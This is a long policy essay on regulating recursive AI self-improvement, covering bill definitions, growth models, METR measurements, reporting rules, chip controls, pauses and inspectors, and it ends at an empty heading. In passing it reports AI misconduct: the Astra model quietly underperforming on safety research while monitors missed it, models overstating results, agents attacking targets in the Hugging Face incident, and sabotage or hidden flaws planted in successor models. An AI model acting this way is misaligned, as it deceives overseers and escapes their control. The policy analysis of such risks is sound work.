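By 23 September, the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, in a release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The narrower definition probably excludes Astra, but it doesn't specify whether the AI is compared with an average person or the best expert, or what counts as one domain. Prosecutors would have to prove the answers in a case where the defendant could face 20 years in prison.

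Even the narrower definition could miss strong recursion. A system might be far better than people at AI research but mediocre at law, medicine and most other work. It could design its successor without meeting the "most domains" test, and the ban might apply only to successors several generations later, when stopping them would be harder. The second part of the definition, about disempowering humanity, might cover such a system sooner. But evaluators cannot let a system attempt this, so they would have to infer the ability from tests of skills such as hacking and persuasion.

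The precursor characteristics have the opposite problem of being too broad. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes misrepresent their work, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive people would cover every leading model. "Modifying its own functions" could mean redesigning the next model or editing the software that an agent runs on. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and monitoring it would be a much milder rule than banning it. The 10²⁵ threshold is broad too. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above it, and better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer operations.

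Casar's own description comes closest to strong recursion. He says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The words "instead of" are difficult to apply because people at Anthropic already supervise some of the research AI does only at a high level. Khanna's definition has a similar weakness, since a company might satisfy it by having an employee approve every step without understanding any of them. If the law covered only systems that both improve themselves and modify their objectives, it would also exempt a system that built ever more capable successors with the same objectives.

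A ban on particular decisions would be easier to apply. The law could, for example, forbid companies from letting AI choose a new model's training objectives or start a large training run unless a named employee had reviewed the decision and could explain it to auditors. Some supervision might still be in name only, but a court would have something more definite to judge than the share of domains in which a model exceeds people.

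### Permanent or conditional

The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary, but he opposes the Sanders and Casar bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also thinks the 3 September version of the proposal was naive about how hard it is to compare AI with people and would let authoritarian governments exploit the rules.

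Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. This would give companies a reason to solve the problem, whereas under a permanent ban they would benefit from solving it only if Congress passed another law.

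The conditional rule also fits the prohibition argument better, because it lapses for any developer that can show that the first premise is false. The two rules might differ little in the short run, since METR's review suggests that no company could give high assurance today. Over time, the conditional rule depends more on the authority's judgement. A company with a persuasive but mistaken safety case could get permission, and a single such error might cause the harm that the prohibition is meant to prevent.

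### Would AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes the assumption that AI systems would improve themselves if they could. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI system threatens the system that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people. When he writes of AI systems wanting or fearing something, he means only that they would act as if they did.

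Salib imagines an AI system that makes paper clips and builds a more capable one to collect steel for it. The new system begins to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on, and destroys the first system when it resists. Copying the first system's goal into the second might not help. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, they compete for the same resources and the more capable one wins.

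Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version. A system that could improve itself before it recognized the danger might go ahead recklessly. One that recognized the danger but could not yet solve alignment would hold back. Salib thinks the second case is much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger but not to solve alignment. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at about that point, at least if the decision were up to AI systems. He also cites findings in game theory suggesting that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people to avoid an arms race.

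At present companies, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next model, and they train the current one to help. The self-improvement loop therefore runs whether or not a successor would serve the current model's goals. Astra also did worse on safety research than on capabilities research. A system wary of more capable successors would be expected to do the opposite, but this is only one model on an unusual set of tasks.

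Under strong recursion, the decision would pass to the AI system, and Salib's argument would become more relevant. But it is only partly reassuring, because he assumes that alignment is hard, which is most of the first premise. A system that secretly refused to build its successor would already be outside its developer's control, and one that solved alignment could build successors that pursued its own goals. Salib says his argument should lower estimates of the risk but is not a reason to oppose careful regulation.

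### Could AI do the safety research?

A better reply to the first premise is that AI may soon help people confirm alignment. The main evidence is the Anthropic study from April 2026, in which AI agents did better than two researchers at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Researchers train the stronger model on the weaker model's output, including its mistakes, and measure how much of the stronger model's ability remains.

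Suppose the weaker model scores 60% on a test, and the stronger one would score 80% with perfect teaching. The two human researchers recovered 23% of that gap, which would mean the stronger model scored 64.6% after learning from the weaker one. The agents recovered 97%, which would mean a score of 79.4%. The agents' time cost about $22 an hour, and they used perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people did. So the agents may not have achieved more per hour, but a company can buy many more hours of their work.

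The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again because people had given them a scoring rubric. There is no such score for whether a model is hiding aims it will act on only once it is more powerful. OpenAI's experience with Astra is another reason for caution, because a developer can see a low score but may never learn that an agent left out a good idea.

A pause on training could also make it harder to fix the method's weakness on full-scale models. Under the Sanders and Casar pause, researchers could probably repeat the small experiments with AI systems already on the market. But to test a method at full scale, they would have to train or fine-tune a model above the 10²⁵ threshold, which the House bill, as The Standard describes it, would forbid until the new department was ready.

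## Would AI progress outrun a government?

A ban, a licence or a waiting period is of little use if the systems it covers are out of date before it takes effect. How long officials would have to act depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating. Economists have modelled the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and outside evaluators have begun to measure how fast the leading companies are progressing.

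### The standard model

Most models of the loop start from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Ord gives Jones's central equation, in which the sign ^ marks a power:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth of *A* falls over time. In Jones's theory, technology has kept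 growing steadily because the number of researchers has grown too.

The next step replaces the people. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute they run on, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. A developer that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

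d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Better software now speeds up research by adding labour (λ), but also slows it down because the easy ideas have already been found (β). With compute fixed, the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues compare them using the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, the same time if *r* is 1, and less time if *r* is above 1. Ord uses the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever *r* is.

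This model counts copies of AI researchers but leaves out how good they are, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which give a developer more AI labour from the same compute, from capability gains, which shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so a million extra AI coders cannot make up for a lack of judgement about what to build. Until AI can do the whole job, the pace depends heavily on how fast the share of tasks that need people shrinks.

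### What r might be

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research today, the second doubling would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take roughly 17 months, after which AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it does now, making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

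That calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached, and assumes that nothing else slows progress. The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Together, their 90% intervals range from 0.38 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1, where growth would fade.

The average for λ, 1.40, is also odd, because Ord's version of the theory takes λ to be at most 1, since adding researchers should not make each of them more productive. If λ is 1 and *r* keeps its value of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of a year and a half. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears.

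Chan and colleagues list reasons the estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in a field, a crude proxy for work inside secretive companies.

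*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI would speed up its own progress without any growth in staff or compute, given that people still do much of the work. By the paper's rough calculation, this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general capability, raised research productivity by 15%. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's public models gained about 16 points. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly ninefold gain in productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or 9% a point, and even that is probably too high, so the threshold had not yet been reached. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

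They also expect spurts of progress that then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free cuts the total by half, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other step. A government that saw the start of such a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

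### How long each round takes

In the standard model, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date if the exponent is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, since some limit would stop the process first. He also shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous, whereas the real loop happens in steps.

His illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Growth without limit in finite time always requires the length of each round of improvement to approach zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time. If rounds have a minimum length,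 such growth cannot happen, however much each round adds.

Growth can still be extremely fast with a minimum generation time. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current score. A system that starts at 10 reaches 110 after the first round, 12,210 after the second and about 149 million after the third, nine months from the start. This growth is faster than exponential, but the score is finite on every date. Such growth hardly appears in the usual economic models, because anything faster than exponential in those models reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once rounds have a minimum length.

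He thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. The growth rate would climb while AI shortened the rounds of improvement, settle at a very high level once they could get no shorter, and fall as the possible improvements ran out. Safety depends on the speed of progress as well as the shape of the curve, because a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would still bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

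A legal waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed, sets a minimum generation time. If developers obeyed it and could not improve their models during the wait, growth without limit would be impossible even with *r* well above 1. The example with the squares shows why Amodei also needs his capability threshold. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

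### Limits inside the laboratory

Automated researchers could produce huge numbers of ideas, but they would need chips to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then looked at how the companies' mix of people and chips changed as chips became cheaper.

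Whitfill and Wu measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and an explosion needs only *r* above 1, as in the standard model. If it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually stalls research unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

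They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, because companies had bought far more compute per employee as its price fell. When they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, because those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. In that case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

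The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and one assumption matters a great deal. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, has about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Definitions may explain some of that gap, but Whitfill and Wu themselves warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. (The research community here is small. Whitfill helped write the estimates of *r*, this study and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.)

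Training time is a more definite obstacle. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a three-month run would have to produce six doublings, a 64-fold gain. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much time either could save. If training runs stay long, the acceleration may level off well before it reaches tenfold.

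Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI research could cope with a shortage better than most fields, because a system can change code, run it and see within minutes or hours whether the result improved. In biology, feedback comes from experiments on living things, which are slower and more expensive. AI might therefore become far better at AI research while improving much more gradually at other work, which would give society some time but would not slow the self-improvement loop.

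### The pace so far

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By the November 2026 report, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

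Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were unlike real work. A computer could score all of them automatically, few penalized mistakes, and none involved dealing with other AI agents. He also thinks METR took its human completion times from too small and unrepresentative a group. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts would predict. These criticisms bear on the level of the curve and perhaps its slope, so anyone planning legislation around the 3.6-month figure should treat it as the fast end of the range for messy work.

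METR's best guess in its study of Anthropic's overall pace is that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

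The figure could be too high or too low. The tests cover work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. thezvi notes that the results for public models alone would also fit a single jump in the spring of 2026 followed by growth at the old rate. The results for Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against this explanation. The difference matters because a one-time jump would give legislators a chance to catch up, whereas a feedback loop with *r* above 1 would keep speeding up progress.

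Individual productivity is a poor guide to company-wide progress. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence. In a separate METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa (2026) instead used the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic merged each day. He calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled if the new code was as good and as concise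 as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Google DeepMind found no comparable effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it may be slow to reflect a recent change. For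 now, the doubling is a finding about one company, and a law based on it would cover other companies that may be moving at different speeds.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress across the industry had accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

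These findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up the coding and optimization in a research programme while people still supply most of the new methods. That would produce a doubling like Anthropic's, but the spurt would run out if AI never learned to develop those methods itself. According to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which ETV Bharat published in full, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

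Researchers' expectations have varied with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. The sample was small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews took place just before Anthropic's acceleration began.

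Well-informed people have since underestimated the speed. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Such underestimates are a reason for legislators not to wait for experts to agree, though they do not prove that the acceleration will continue.

### Eighteen months of rulemaking

Suppose an agency needs 18 months to draft a rule, consult the public and bring the final version into force. If the length of tasks AI systems can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, a factor of 32. Systems that could do 27-hour tasks at the start could do tasks of about 860 hours by the end, or roughly five months of full-time work. They would be able to do month-long projects about halfway through, so a rule meant to be in force before then would be about eight months late.

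Real legislation is no faster. Representative Obernolte hoped the Frontier Act would get a hearing about four months after he introduced it, which is long enough for the task horizon to double once. Congress moved much faster over Covid-19, but it mostly had to approve spending, which is simpler than agreeing on a test for dangerous AI research.

The next table shows how much progress, measured at today's pace, would happen during each of three procedures if development continued. The durations are illustrative.

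| Procedure | At today's pace | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, 18 months | 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| Review of one model, 90 days | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Emergency order, one week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

Progress would take time to become ten times faster. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles nine times during that period, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. An agency that started work on the first day of full automation would therefore finish with a rule about three years out of date. If it then spent another 18 months revising the rule, AI would advance by at least as much as it would in 15 years at today's pace.

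### Which controls keep up

Controls fail under rapid AI progress if officials have to keep up with developers, but they can still work if developers have to wait for officials. At today's pace, or twice that, both kinds can work, because inspectors have time to read quarterly reports, auditors can visit laboratories, and an agency can revise its rules as it learns. As progress speeds up, fixed numbers in rules go out of date first. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, so a capability threshold that officials revise only once a year could be wrong by a factor of ten before each revision. Prizes and reserved computing time for useful research would still work, although officials would have to change the goals more often.

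If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, a quarterly report could be out of date by the equivalent of two and a half years of current progress. Officials would need a continuous feed of data from the companies, and probably AI systems of their own to analyze it. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking, but officials would then depend on the same kind of technology they were checking. New rules would come too late to matter, and lawsuits could do little more than compensate victims.

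A rule that already forbids the next step until someone approves it makes the developer wait while the agency works. If a developer may not use a new model for research during a 90-day review, some progress would continue with older models, but officials would no longer be trying to write rules for a system that the developer had already replaced. A ban on strong recursion would have the same advantage if it were in force beforehand, since it would not need updating for every new model. The managers of a government-led project could react faster than any outside regulator, because they would already have the authority to halt the work.

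The faster AI advances, the more progress such rules would delay. A 90-day halt delays three months of progress at today's pace, but at ten times that pace it would delay as much progress as we now make in two and a half years. Companies would have much more reason to evade the halt or lobby against it, and people hoping for a cure could lose more from each unnecessary extension. A legislature that wants the option of slowing an intelligence explosion would do better to settle the length of the halt, the grounds for extending it and the right of appeal before progress speeds up.

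It would also have to choose what activates the power. One person Field and colleagues interviewed said that a limit could handicap useful work if set too early and be useless when needed if set too late. Another pointed out that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less it has to do with the explosion people are worried about. The value of *r* would make a poor trigger because estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. Ord adds that rough measurements close to that borderline cannot show whether growth will explode or fade. A law could instead refer to something that has already happened, such as AI doing a specified share of research with only high-level supervision, or a measured doubling in the rate of progress.

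Even those signals arrive late. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one, and the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached that point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR dates the change of pace to around October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, about 13 months later. Some of that delay is unavoidable, since it takes several data points to tell a new trend from noise. A legislature could allow for the delay by setting the trigger well below the level it fears and, in case the alarm is false, making the first consequence a few weeks' wait and a closer inspection.

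## Could a government see and interrupt the process?

A government can trigger a waiting period or an inspection only if it knows how far a company has automated its research. Officials learn about AI products partly from customer complaints, outside researchers' tests and news reports. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a model that only its developer uses produces none of this evidence.

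### Why outsiders see so little

Models that companies use internally often have fewer safeguards and more freedom than the versions they sell. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and research systems that can read a company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A company may also adjust such a model every week and copy it into several variants, which would leave officials with no release date at which to examine a finished product.

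Much of the research consists of experiments too small for outsiders to notice, though together they can use far more compute than the final training runs. If a company runs a thousand experiments of 10²² operations each, they total 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, but each experiment uses only a thousandth of that. A satellite image would show the same busy data centre whether it held one huge training run or the thousand experiments.

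Even people who can see the work disagree about what it means. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers think Good's feedback loop is starting, while others think people are just using ordinary tools. A regulator would therefore need measurements that distinguish the two.

### What companies could report

Companies do not yet supply those measurements regularly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published in October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated or how much compute they give to experiments that AI directs. Companies also do not report how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. That figure would be the most informative about strong recursion, but it is also the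 hardest to produce because an idea may pass back and forth between a researcher and a model many times.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators and suggests that companies report four of them confidentially to governments. Companies would describe AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to pursue and when to start a training run. They would report how often AI systems tried to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. They would also report how they divide compute among activities and the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. If AI is replacing researchers, more compute should go to running models inside the company, and compute should take a growing share of the research budget.

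Any of these figures could mislead by itself. The share spent on compute also rises when chips become more expensive. A company can count only the sabotage it detects, so a low count might mean well-behaved models or bad monitoring. OpenAI's monitors, for example, mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would therefore read the indicators together. They would worry if AI took a larger part in major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. They also propose planting sabotage to see how much the company's oversight catches, which would help an official interpret a low count.

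*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that this exercise tests whether monitoring catches sabotage but provides little evidence about whether the people in charge understand the research. It adds that neither Anthropic nor the other company whose published metrics it examines has proposed metric levels that would trigger limits. An official could therefore receive all 14 indicators on time and still have no rule for acting on them.

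### What the law requires

By January 2026, three sets of rules covered internal use to some extent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers. The EU's code of practice sets out how signatories can comply with the AI Act. The table lists each set's requirements as Kwon and Casper describe them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Mainly a high-level description of safety processes |
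| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Serious incidents throughout a model's life |
| Other help for officials | Protection for some whistleblowers | A register of developers, which they renew every two years | A duty to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially |
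| Main gap | No register, and no independent check on the summaries | No whistleblower protection, and no independent check on the summaries | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |

Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company might give a new model to ten researchers at first and to the whole research staff two months later, and it would be unclear when extensive use began.

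Companies also decide which changes are important enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company treats each adjustment as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. As written, the EU code is stronger because it links reassessment to changes in capability, such as access to new tools, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

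The EU AI Act's coverage of internal models is untested. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal research agents, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a system that speeds up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption, but a company with a lot at stake might well argue that it does.

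A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Officials would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about. This is easier with leading companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because officials already know who they are, but officials don't know which unreleased models those companies have or what the models can do.

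### What Anthropic told investors

In early November 2026, the public learned from an amended filing for Anthropic's share offering that the company might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognized significant accelerations immediately and might miss one in future.

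Such statements carry some weight because US securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about important risks. But the law protects people who buy shares, and Anthropic made the disclosure when it needed to raise money. A developer that stays private has no such duty to the public. Faster research may also attract investors, not only worry them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

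Reaching the threshold is not in itself a safety incident, so the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines do not apply. California officials may have had earlier notice through the quarterly summaries, but these are confidential. Anthropic chose the threshold, measures its own progress towards it, and was considering changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that governs its response. A legislature could copy the threshold into law and require companies to tell a regulator within days of suspecting they had crossed it.

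### Chips and data centres

A regulator who received such a warning and wanted to act would find the equipment easier to control than the research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large data centres are easy to detect, their owners can shut users out, officials can count chips, and very few companies make the best chips. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

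A government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers make each year. It could also buy most new chips for a public reserve and release them gradually. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months, after which the reserve might fill only half of the outstanding orders. Both methods would slow the growth of compute over several years, but neither would remove the chips that companies already have, which may be enough for an intelligence explosion driven by software.

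Cutting a data centre's power or network connection would stop everything in it, including services that hospitals and businesses depend on. A more selective method would build a digital licence into each chip, which would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed the licence. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of enforcement highly speculative and warn that hackers or a misaligned AI system might take over the mechanism. Developers could also evade the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or combining many weaker ones.

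In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials can therefore act against a model without waiting for a new law. But export controls limit who may obtain a technology and do not by themselves stop a developer from using its own model for research.

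### Pausing particular workloads

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the option of ordering a pause in particular research workloads. Such an order could halt the agents that write training code while the company kept serving customers from the same building. The pause might take minutes or hours to carry out if everyone had rehearsed the procedure. Training programs save their progress at intervals, so the company would lose time but little finished work.

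The company could put the idle chips to other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that once automated research passes a risk threshold, the government should encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest work into safety research, defences or new applications. A pause would then cost companies less, and they would have less reason to resist it.

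A selective pause works only if someone can distinguish research from other computing. The same model on the same chips may answer a customer one second and write training code the next. A company could disguise its research agents as customers, and one that owned its data centres would have to enforce the order against itself. Cloud providers are more independent, but they earn money from the work they would have to stop. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues propose that regulators make the decisions and providers handle only the technical enforcement. IFP also wants government and industry to build a data centre designed for outsiders to verify.

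### Isolated facilities

An isolated facility prevents escape and theft, though it does not slow the research inside. The strongest version is an air gap, a complete separation from outside networks, which Chan and colleagues suggest for some tests. It works even if nobody has noticed a problem. That would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, when, according to the National Law Review, the developer did not detect its agents' activity until one of their targets began tracking the attack.

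OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents from one another, so companies would have to test their barriers, not just promise them. Research agents also need software and data from outside, and each transfer could go wrong. The work eventually has to leave the building too, and if a system has hidden a flaw in its successor, staff will carry the flaw out with the finished model. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence future systems in the same way.

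Building and testing a secure site takes time, so a government that wanted isolation during an intelligence explosion would have to require it beforehand.

### Inspectors inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have real-time access to a plant's monitoring data. An inspector with similar access at an AI company could learn about a new model on its first day of internal use, months before the public. If the law let the inspector order a temporary halt, the company could stop the same day; otherwise, the inspector could only report to someone who had that power.

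The nuclear comparison is weaker on what inspectors would look at. A reactor has gauges, and engineers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous, but no instrument measures how well people still understand automated research.

Inspectors would do better to examine decisions. They could ask for the company's permission list, one of the 14 proposed indicators, which records what AI systems may do without human approval. They could then pick a recent training run and ask the employee who approved it to explain why. The National Law Review suggests borrowing a rule from finance, where brokerage firms must name the people who supervise their automated systems. For each highly autonomous system, an AI company would name a senior person who was responsible for it, understood it and had authority to pause it. If that senior person could not explain the run, the inspector would have good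 reason to suspect that human control was only nominal.

This kind of inspection depends on experts whom AI companies also want to hire. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which means the company takes in $84 million in about half a day. Inspectors could also grow too close to the staff they work with. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce this problem, but they would need time to learn how each laboratory works.

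### The AI Kill Switch Act

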